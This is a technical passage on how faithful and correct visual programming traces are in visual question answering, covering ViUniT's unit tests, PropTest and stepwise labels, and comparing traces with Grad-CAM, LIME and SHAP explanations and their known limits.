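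NS-VQA's programs are hard to check on questions that don't come from CLEVR's generator. On CLEVR-Humans, a set of questions that people wrote about the same kind of pictures, NS-VQA's best accuracy was 67.8%. The parser learned to handle the new wording from answers alone, so an unknown number of its correct answers may come from spurious programs.

### One call that does all the work

Systems such as VisProg and ViperGPT get their programs from a language model, which can write code without any reward for correct answers. Their programs can also call a general question-answering model, which makes it harder to say what counts as a correct program.

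ViperGPT's instructions to the language model describe a function called simple_query, which answers a question about an image or part of one. To find the colour of the curtain to the right of the mirror, a good program locates the mirror, crops the picture to the area on its right, and calls simple_query with "What color is the curtain?" But a program could also pass the entire question to simple_query in a single line. This program would express the question perfectly, and its trace would contain only the question and the answer.

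The instructions say simple_query is for basic perception, not complex reasoning, but the function accepts any text. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* shows a VisProg-style program in which a single call contains the question of whether there is an image displaying outward on the inverted screen. The question-answering model has to find a screen, determine whether it is inverted, and identify what it displays. The trace records only the result, a "yes" with a probability of 0.56.

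*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) measured how much of ViperGPT's performance came from BLIP-2, the vision-language model behind simple_query. BLIP-2 alone often did better than ViperGPT or accounted for most of its performance. Yet ViperGPT kept about 84 to 87% of its performance without BLIP-2, so the other modules could often find the answer too.

Many of these systems also pass the whole question to a model like BLIP-2 when a program crashes. *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports results with and without this fallback. Programs written by CodeLlama-7B, a small code-writing model, answered 36.0% of GQA questions correctly without the fallback and 44.8% with it. About one in five of the correct answers with the fallback therefore came directly from BLIP-2, so the program does not explain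 them.

### How often are the programs wrong?

Panagopoulou and colleagues had people read 100 programs that CodeLlama-7B wrote for GQA questions, all of which gave the right answer. The readers judged 33% of the programs incorrect. (One sentence in the paper's introduction gives 33% as the share that were correct, but this conflicts with the abstract and the other figures.) About 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of the total, needed significant rewriting.

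An audit of wrong answers, like VisProg's, can't find wrong programs that give the right answer. Even if it finds few program errors, many right answers may still come from these spurious programs.

Panagopoulou and colleagues built ViUniT to catch wrong programs that give right answers. It uses *unit tests*, an idea from software engineering. A unit test runs a piece of code on an input whose correct output is known. In ViUniT, the input is a picture and the output is the answer to a question about it.

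A language model reads the question and writes short descriptions of possible pictures, each with its expected answer. ViUniT chooses five of them, first making sure to include different answers and then favouring descriptions that differ from one another. An image generator draws the pictures, and every candidate program runs on all five.

A program scores 1 for each expected answer, 0 for any other answer and −0.1 for a crash, and its final score is the average. The table applies this rule to the question "Is there a blue chair in the image?", using five descriptions from the paper's instructions. The "chair only" program is made up and doesn't check the colour. The program that crashes is from the same instructions and calls the colour check with an argument missing.

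| Picture | Expected | Correct program | Chair only | Crashing program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A room with a red chair | no | no | yes | crash |
| A room with a blue chair under the window | yes | yes | yes | crash |
| An empty room | no | no | no | no |
| A garden with a blue chair | yes | yes | yes | crash |
| A room with several chairs, all red | no | no | yes | crash |
| Score | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

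If the user's own picture shows a blue chair, the "chair only" program gives the right answer and a plausible trace, but it fails on the two pictures with red chairs. NS-CL relies on the same principle in training, but ViUniT creates the extra scenes for each question.

Hiding the candidate programs from the language model that wrote the tests worked better, at least when there were many programs and tests. Perhaps a model that sees the code is more likely to write tests that share the code's assumptions.

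### What the 40% reduction measures

ViUniT generated five programs for each question and used the one with the highest score. Panagopoulou and colleagues report that this led to 40% fewer programs that gave the right answer for the wrong reasons.

That figure comes from a comparison in which two experienced Python programmers graded 200 programs that had given correct answers, 100 from the ordinary set-up and 100 selected by ViUniT. The grades were 0 (correct), 1 (answers the question but has some issues), 2 (incorrect) and 3 (irrelevant).

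| Average grade | Ordinary set-up | With ViUniT |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 77% | 86% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 or more | 14% | 5% |

The share of programs graded worse than 1 fell from 23% to 14%, a relative drop of 39%. The 23% matches the share that needed significant rewriting, which suggests that the other 10% of programs in the original count of 33% had only minor problems. The paper calls the programs in the top row "fully correct", although a grade of 1 allows some issues.

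With only 100 programs in each group, a fall from 23 to 14 could be due to chance. The fall from 14 to 5 among the worst programs is somewhat stronger evidence. The graders also disagreed fairly often. When all four grades were counted separately, their agreement was 0.24 and 0.30 for the two groups, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

ViUniT raised CodeLlama-7B's accuracy on GQA from 36.0% to 49.3%. If the graded programs were typical, bad programs with right answers fell from about 8 in every 100 questions to 7, while acceptable programs with right answers rose from about 28 to 42. Bad programs therefore made up a smaller share of right answers mainly because ViUniT added acceptable ones.

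Some of the gain in accuracy came from avoiding crashes. Taking the most common answer from five programs, without tests, gave 42.5%. When crashed programs could fall back on BLIP-2, that method reached 49.1%, almost the same as ViUniT's 49.3%. So accuracy alone is weak evidence that the tests were finding faulty logic on GQA, and the main evidence comes from the two graders.

Panagopoulou and colleagues also used the test scores as a reward for training the program-writing model. Accuracy was 1.3 points higher than when they rewarded correct answers, averaged over two models and three datasets, even though this reward didn't use the correct answers. The share of programs that crashed fell from 14.5% to 11.8% for one model and from 11.7% to 4.7% for the other.

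Repairing a program can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. When ViUniT put failing programs through a second round of correction, accuracy on GQA fell from 45.8% to 44.4% with one of the models. The researchers suggest that some of these programs had reached the right answer through faulty logic, and that correcting the logic exposed other errors.

### What can a passed test show?

A passed test shows that the program and the vision models it calls returned the expected answer on one picture. Passing five tests makes it less likely that the program got the right answers by chance, but it doesn't show that every step is right. The single-line program that sends the whole question to simple_query can pass all five tests if BLIP-2 answers correctly, but its trace won't explain how BLIP-2 reached those answers.

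The tests are often wrong. Three people checked 300 of them and found that the expected answer matched the image in 75% of cases overall and 68% on GQA. The most common fault was a missing object. If the image generator leaves out a blue chair that the test asks about, a correct program will answer "no" and fail, while a program that always answers "yes" will pass.

If five tests each have a 68% chance of being valid, and their faults are independent, all five will be valid only about 15% of the time. Even a perfect program with perfect vision models would score 0.8 or more in only about half of cases. Invalid tests do less harm when ViUniT compares programs than when it uses a fixed pass mark, because the programs being compared are all run on the same tests.

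ViUniT ignores a program and uses a general model instead when the program scores below 0.7 on its tests. Some of the programs it rejected on image-and-text matching tasks had given the right answer. People inspected 40 of these and judged 65% unreliable, so the tests seem to have rejected a fair number of sound programs too.

A failed test is also ambiguous, because a correct program can fail when a vision model makes a mistake, such as a detector missing a chair that is clearly in the picture.

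### Checking the answer or the steps

*PropTest* (Koo, Yang et al., 2024) uses a kind of test that needs no extra pictures. A language model first lists properties that any sensible answer should have, then uses them to guide the program it writes. For "What kind of cuisine is this?", the answer should be text, be one or two words long, and name a type of cuisine. The test checks the last property by asking a language model.

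These tests improve the code. With Llama3-8B as the programmer and no fallback model, accuracy on GQA rose from 39.1% to 43.8%. But they can't detect a spurious program, because a right answer has the same properties whether or not the program that produced it is correct. They also miss many wrong answers. If the right answer is "no", a program that returns "yes" still passes a test that only checks that the answer is "yes" or "no".

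PropTest also sends more questions to the fallback model than ViperGPT does. On GQA, 3.3% of ViperGPT's programs failed to run, whereas 10.0% of PropTest's either failed to run or failed a test. PropTest also instructs the language model to write programs that pass the whole question to simple_query if they don't find an answer. A trace might therefore list several steps that found nothing, followed by a simple_query call that produced the answer without using them.

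Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, label the individual steps. Their test set has 5,509 steps from 1,934 programs, which a language model has rewritten as ordinary sentences. Each step gets three labels:

| Label | What a step must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Run without an error |
| Logic | Pass an extended version of PropTest, with added tests for operations such as "and", "or" and "not" |
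| Attribute | Return a value that other models confirm |

Labeling each step could separate a program that filters for the wrong thing from a vision model that misidentifies a dog. But the labels measure less than their names suggest. A step that runs counts as relevant even if it has nothing to do with the question, and a step with faulty logic can still return a value in the right format. The automatic labels were 83% similar to labels that people assigned.

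The models Gao and colleagues tested were much better at predicting whether a step would run than whether it was right. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched 82.2% of the relevance labels, 54.7% of the logic labels and 56.8% of the attribute labels. A smaller model trained on 20,000 similar steps matched 92.3%, 61.0% and 58.9%. Errors in the labels probably explain some of the disagreement, but asking another model to check each line of a trace doesn't look like a reliable way to find spurious programs.

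### Newer models

CodeLlama-7B was small even in 2024, and current models write much better code, so their rate is probably lower than its 33%. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for the strongest models of 2026. The closest recent figures are for models that zoom into parts of a picture.

*CodeV* (2025) checked whether two such models' close-ups contained the object the question asked about, counting only questions the models had answered correctly. They did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. The paper calls these close-ups "faithful", but a close-up of the right object may have had no effect on the answer. When Wang and colleagues gave DeepEyes the wrong close-ups, its accuracy hardly changed.

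*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) found that DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and the model from *CodeV* zoomed in on more than 94% of questions, although zooming never raised scores on two benchmarks by more than 3 points and sometimes lowered them. The paper's explanation, which resembles the problem with NS-CL's parser, is that the models could answer many training questions without a close-up, so a useless close-up earned the same reward as a useful one. It proposes training on questions where the right close-up helps the model answer. According to *FaithEyes* (2026), adding a reward for each use of a tool doesn't work, because the model then uses tools more often without getting more useful results.

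*VisualCoding* also tests a program on many scenes. Its language model writes one program for a family of tasks, runs it on labelled examples, and revises it using the wrong answers. The system then learns a rule for when to accept the program's answer and checks that rule on held-out tasks. This catches a program that is right about one picture by luck, but can miss one that exploits a regularity shared by all the examples.

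## How do execution traces compare with post hoc explanations?

Most neural networks don't run a program, so they leave no record of steps to check. To explain one of their answers, researchers can use a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after the model is trained. The best-known methods score each part of the input by its effect on the answer. For images, researchers usually display these scores as a heat map.

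### How Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP work

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described a method for networks that process pictures in convolutional layers. Such a layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each region of the picture. For a given answer, Grad-CAM first computes a weight for every feature map:

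αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the network's score for the answer, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k in one cell, and Z is the number of cells. The derivative measures how much the score would change if that value rose slightly, and the weight is the average over all cells. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative results with 0:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a map that responds to cubes has a weight of 0.5 and a map that responds to spheres has a weight of −0.2. A region with values of 2 and 0 on these maps gets a heat of 1.0. A region with values of 0 and 3 would get −0.6, but Grad-CAM replaces negative totals with 0. The regions form a coarse grid, often 14 by 14 cells, which Grad-CAM stretches over the picture.

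Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any answer, including one the network didn't give. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only a model's outputs and so works on any model. It divides a picture into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output for each altered picture. It then looks for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum over a few patches, that minimises

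Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

In this formula, f(z) is the original model's output for the altered picture z, and z′ lists the patches still visible. The weight π(z) is larger when z is closer to the original picture, and Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a formula from game theory, where it divides a payment among players who earned it together. Their method, SHAP, gives feature i the score

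φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every selection S of the other features, n is the total number of features, and f(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. In other words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. With 36 patches there are about 69 billion selections, so in practice SHAP usually relies on approximations.

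Suppose a picture has two patches, one showing a cube and the other a sphere, and a network is asked "Is there a cube left of the sphere?" Its score for "yes" is 0.9 when both patches are visible and 0.1 otherwise. If we reveal the cube first, the score stays at 0.1, and revealing the sphere then adds 0.8. If we reveal the sphere first, the cube adds the 0.8 instead. SHAP averages over the two orders, so it gives each patch 0.4.

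If LIME gave equal weight to all four versions of this picture, it would also give each patch 0.4, but with a starting value of −0.1. Its simple model would then predict 0.7 for the full picture instead of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee prevent this mismatch in SHAP by requiring the scores and the starting value to add up to the model's actual output. They also require that a missing feature scores 0, and that a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Among explanations that add up separate scores, only the Shapley formula meets all these conditions.

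Even so, the two scores of 0.4 don't show that the network needed both objects. A network that added 0.4 for any cube and 0.4 for any sphere, wherever they stood, would get the same SHAP values. A program would show the difference, because only one version would contain a relate operation.

### One wrong answer, explained in different ways

Consider the version of NS-VQA whose shape recogniser had learned colour. A picture shows a green sphere A, with a red cube B and a grey cube C to its left and a yellow cube D to its right. The question is how many cubes are left of the green sphere. The right answer is 2, but perception labels the red cube a cylinder:

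| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| scene | A, B, C, D |
| filter (green, sphere) | A |
| unique | object A |
| relate (left) | B, C |
| filter (cube) | C |
| count | 1 |

Grad-CAM can't explain this answer directly, because the executor's Python functions have no gradients. SHAP can, if we treat each object as a feature and hide objects from the picture. The system doesn't count B, so hiding B doesn't change the answer, whatever else is visible, unless it changes how perception labels the other objects. If those labels stay the same, B's SHAP value is exactly 0.

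So the object that caused the mistake scores 0. A reader who knows that B should have counted might infer from the zero that something went wrong with B, but couldn't tell what. B would also score 0 if the detector had missed it, if perception had placed it on the wrong side of the sphere, or if the program had filtered for grey cubes. The trace rules out all three, because B is in the scene, passes the relate step and disappears at filter (cube).

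If an ordinary network gave the same wrong answer, we could compute a Grad-CAM map for that answer. A bright patch over B would suggest that B affected the score for "1", but it wouldn't show whether the network had counted B or rejected it.

| Question about the error | Grad-CAM | LIME or SHAP | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the picture mattered? | Roughly | Roughly | Only down to whole objects |
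| Which concept did the system misjudge? | No | No | Yes, after comparison with the picture |
| Why did it misjudge the concept? | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| What would change the answer? | Not reliably | Only by further tests | Yes, for edits to the table or program |

The third row depends on where the misleading cue is. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A trace that contained only "nurse" would not have shown them that the network was using faces and hairstyles.

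LIME exposed a similar problem in a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied partly on the word "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

These cues had their own place in the input, but the red cube's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heat map over the cube can't show which one the network used. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, writing that no selection of patches can explain why a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

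### Does the heat map depend on the network?

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some kinds of heat map were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using any trained model.

They then tested whether the maps change when the network does. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the layer nearest the output. In the other, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on new pictures, so an explanation of what it had learned should look quite different from one of a normally trained network.

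Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the score back to the pixels, failed because its maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps for a sharper picture, also failed.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, gave a less clear result. With random weights, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the scores no longer matched the original scores on which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looked only at the brightness of the pixels could easily miss this.

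*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the pictures. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures, and its maps highlighted the relevant object. So the 2018 failures don't prove that the method always ignores the network, but a user still can't assume that it works on a new set of pictures.

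LIME has a different weakness. It fits its simple model to a sample of altered inputs, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this adds uncertainty of its own. A single set of scores doesn't show how much the scores would vary with another sample.

NS-VQA's trace would easily pass the random-weight test, because randomising the perception network would make the table of objects meaningless, and the trace would show this. The test could reveal more about learned modules. If randomising only the find module hardly changed the answers, the later modules would have to be getting their information elsewhere, as the flexible count module could.

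### Heat maps graded with the help of programs

CLEVR's gold programs identify the objects that a question concerns, which makes another test possible. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used that information to build *CLEVR-XAI*, a benchmark with 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones. They used it to compare ten explanation methods on a Relation Network, a neural network that does well on CLEVR without producing a trace.

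They score a heat map in two ways. *Mass accuracy* is the share of the total heat that falls on the relevant objects. *Rank accuracy* is the share of the K hottest pixels that lie on the relevant objects, where K is the number of pixels those objects cover. If the relevant object covers 500 pixels and receives 60% of the heat, the mass accuracy is 0.6. If 400 of the 500 hottest pixels lie on it, the rank accuracy is 0.8. Heat spread evenly over a 320-by-480 picture would give a mass accuracy of only 0.003 for the same object.

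For complex questions, it is less clear which objects are relevant. In one of the paper's examples, the program finds the shiny objects, picks out the small brown sphere among them, and selects everything else of the same size. The strictest answer key contains only the sphere. A broader one adds the other small objects, and the broadest also includes a large shiny cylinder that the program found at first but then filtered out. Each is a reasonable reading of "relevant", so a heat map's score depends partly on which key the researchers use.

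Arras and colleagues converted the colour channels of each heat map into a single value in ten ways and reported the best result for each method. They also tuned the methods' settings on the benchmark. This is a fair way to compare methods at their best, but someone explaining a new answer has no correct explanation to check the settings against.

A high score shows that the heat map highlights the right objects, not that the network used them properly. A heat map for the shape recogniser that had learned colour could get a perfect score, because the colour it relied on was on the right object. If a network ignored a relevant object, a faithful heat map would leave that object dark and get a lower score. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against testing faithfulness with gold labels applies here, although CLEVR's uninformative backgrounds rule out some misleading cues.

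Some answers depend on an object being absent from the image. If the question is whether there is a purple cube and there is none, the trace can show an empty set, but a heat map has nothing obvious to highlight. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps were sometimes zero everywhere, and they excluded those cases from their analysis.

### What the scores can't tell us

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive score from SHAP, Integrated Gradients or similar methods doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant, though people often read the scores this way.

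For example, suppose a model rates loan applicants by credit score alone, giving 0.2 to a typical applicant and 0.8 to the applicant who wants an explanation. These methods are *complete*, meaning the scores they give the features must add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, here the typical applicant's 0.2. Credit score is the only feature, so it gets +0.6. But the explanation would be +0.6 whether the model's output was rising, falling or flat around this applicant's credit score, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a higher credit score would help.

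Bilodeau and colleagues extended this argument to models with many features, provided the models are flexible enough, as neural networks generally are. They compared methods with random guessing. Someone who guesses "rising" with probability p, regardless of the model, is right for a share p of rising models and 1 − p of falling ones, so the two success rates add up to 1. If a method is complete and treats separate additive effects separately, no rule that uses only its scores can guarantee a higher total.

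This guarantee concerns the worst cases, so SHAP may still be informative about many particular models. However, the paper's experiments with eight datasets also showed failures on average. Plain gradients are reliable for very small changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input repeatedly and observing the output. NS-VQA allows a test of this kind without editing the image, by changing "cylinder" to "cube" in its table and running the program again.

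Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit on how features can be ranked across retrained models. Suppose income and debt are strongly correlated, and one model relies more on income while an equally good one relies more on debt. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and debt first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete ranking, which covers every pair of features, has to put either income or debt first. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete.

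A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable feature rankings in 68%. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but left features with equal effects tied. The average also describes a group of models, so it may not explain the one that rejected a particular applicant.

Traces can look more stable than the systems that generate them. Two training runs might produce recognisers that rely on different cues, as the two versions of NS-VQA's shape recogniser do, and the traces could still be identical.

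### Rudin's case for interpretable models

We could avoid these problems by using models that don't need post hoc explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She also disputed that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, especially for data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or criminal record.

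Lundberg and Lee, who designed a post hoc method, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Selvaraju and colleagues, who designed another, say that a fully faithful explanation of a deep network might have to be a complete description of it. Both groups use approximations because such a description would be too complicated to read.

Evidence from question answering is mixed on whether explainable models are less accurate. Hu and colleagues reported 98.9% on CLEVR for MAC, which has no named modules, compared with 96.5% for their module network with expert programs and 93.0% without them. They took this as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But NS-VQA, whose executor is completely transparent, scored 99.8% with the help of labelled scenes.

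Interpretability seems to reduce accuracy more on GQA's photographs. The error rates that Amizadeh and colleagues published imply that LXMERT answered about 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 54.8% for the adjusted version of ∇-FOL. But LXMERT had also learned from far more images and text beforehand, so interpretability may account for only part of the gap.

Rudin's argument supports a symbolic executor more clearly than a whole program-executing system, because the system's perception network is still a black box. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about untested claims of built-in interpretability applies here too.

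A trace is also limited to what its operations can express. ∇-FOL's rules cover nearly all of GQA's questions, but a question such as whether a room looks welcoming has no obvious program. ViperGPT would probably pass it to a general question-answering model, and the trace would then contain one opaque step. Researchers could still apply LIME and SHAP to that model, or to a commercial system that outsiders cannot rebuild.

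### Explanations in words

*CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) adds written explanations, generated from the ground-truth scenes and programs, to CLEVR's questions. A network can learn from these to produce an answer together with a sentence about the objects that justify it.

This sentence resembles a trace, but the network doesn't have to use it to find the answer. In the example with the red cube, the network might write that there are two cubes left of the sphere and still answer 1, a contradiction that a reader would notice. If it wrote that there is one cube, the sentence and the answer would agree, but both could come from the same hidden mistake. Training on correct explanations rewards sentences that match the gold scene, whatever the network did internally.

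Current vision-language models write much longer chains of reasoning, and some add close-ups of the picture. In the October 2025 experiment in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, the researchers used GPT-4o to insert mistakes into the text and, in a separate test, replaced each close-up with a wrong region. The table shows the effects on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details. The last model in the table is the paper's own, which earned extra reward during training for close-ups that were small and contained enough information to answer the question.

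| Model | Change with altered text (points) | Change with wrong close-ups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| The paper's model | −17.8 | −3.7 |

The test with wrong close-ups kept the text fixed. If the text already described the real close-up, replacing that close-up afterwards might change little even if the model had used it. The 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues makes this explanation less likely for DeepEyes. They supplied wrong close-ups while the model was still working, and its accuracy hardly changed.

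GPT-4o also judged whether the close-ups alone contained enough information to answer the question. It found that they did in 59% of cases for DeepEyes and 76% for the paper's model, a clear improvement in the record that people see. There is weaker evidence that the model also relied more on its close-ups. On another benchmark, HR-Bench, wrong close-ups lowered its average accuracy by only 0.6 points for one image size and 1.7 for the other, and neither drop was statistically significant.

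In *Journey Before Destination* (December 2025), Uppaal, Htut and colleagues examined the written steps instead. They separated statements about the picture from steps of inference and had Claude 4 Sonnet check the statements against the picture. For ThinkLite-VL, a small reasoning model, between 8.4% and 22.0% of these statements were wrong, depending on the benchmark. The paper calls the wrong statements "visually unfaithful", but the test measures what this report calls correctness.

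Their remedy was to have Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag bad statements so that the small model could rewrite them:

| Benchmark | Wrong statements before and after (%) | Answer accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |

Reducing the number of wrong statements didn't always improve accuracy. With a different model as the checker, wrong statements on MMVP fell to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.0% to 32.0%. For OpenVLThinker, another reasoning model, wrong statements fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, while accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.7%. If the answers followed strictly from the written steps, we would expect correcting the steps to help more consistently, although a correction can also expose a later error.

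All these models were small, and today's best models may describe pictures more accurately. But they still write their own answers, which can be inconsistent with the description even when it is accurate.

### What people learn from explanations

In practice, many users want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do. Selvaraju and colleagues first tested an easier task. They showed 43 online workers photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two a heat map was meant to show. The workers were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with Guided Backpropagation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so even the better result was modest.

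Another 54 workers compared heat maps from two networks that had given the same correct answer. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, on a scale from −2 to 2 where positive numbers favour the more accurate network. The workers apparently recognised the better network from its heat maps, but both methods later failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The workers may instead have preferred the clearer pictures, since the networks had different architectures and architecture affects the look of a heat map even with random weights.

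In *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations help people predict a question-answering model's answers and failures. Existing explanations, including heat maps, didn't help, although people did predict the model better after seeing its responses.

The study by Hu and colleagues found slightly more favorable results for module networks. Judging by the 95% confidence intervals, people detected failures more often than chance for only one of the three networks, the one trained without expert programs. The steps people saw included attention maps over the picture, so the study tested the program and heat map together. It also compared different networks, and a better test would show people the same network's failures with and without its trace.

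Popularity with users is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because people's intuitions about a model can be wrong. Lundberg and Lee found that SHAP agreed better with people's intuitions than earlier methods did, which makes its scores more plausible but not necessarily more accurate.

### Using both kinds of explanation

A heat map is easier to interpret when it explains a single module's output. For the red cube, we could compute a Grad-CAM map for the shape recogniser's output "cylinder" instead of the final count. The trace has already identified the object and the concept, so the map only has to show which pixels led to that label. If the recogniser relied on a shadow or a neighbouring object, the map might reveal it. In VisProg, the same approach could show which part of a crop led the question-answering network to label a chair plastic.

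The symbolic part can provide a *contrastive explanation*, which is an explanation of why the answer was 1 rather than 2. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a version for heat maps that reverses the sign of the gradients, so that the map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in a given answer. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the dog. The map shows where a change might matter, but someone has to make the change to find out whether it does.

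Eiter, Geibinger and colleagues (2023) computed contrastive explanations from logic programs in *A Logic-based Approach to Contrastive Explainability for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*. Their system for CLEVR writes the scene and the question as facts and the operations as rules in answer-set programming, where a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* prints some of these rules. Under one rule, an object passes from step T to step T + 1 if step T filters for green, the set at step T contains the object, and the object is green. Another rule rejects any solution in which two different objects reach a `unique` operation.

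To explain why the answer was 1 and not 2, the solver can look for changes to the scene that would make the answer 2. A designer can attach a penalty to every changed fact, so that the solver prefers the smallest change. In the example, either changing B from a cylinder to a cube or moving the yellow cube D to the left of the sphere is enough. Both require one change, so a person has to look at the picture to see that B's label is the real mistake.

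Changing B's colour in the table would not change the answer to 2, because no rule connects colour with shape. Only the perception network connects them. To find that connection, we could render the scene again with B in grey and run the whole system on the new picture. The recogniser would then probably label B a cube, and the answer would change to 2.
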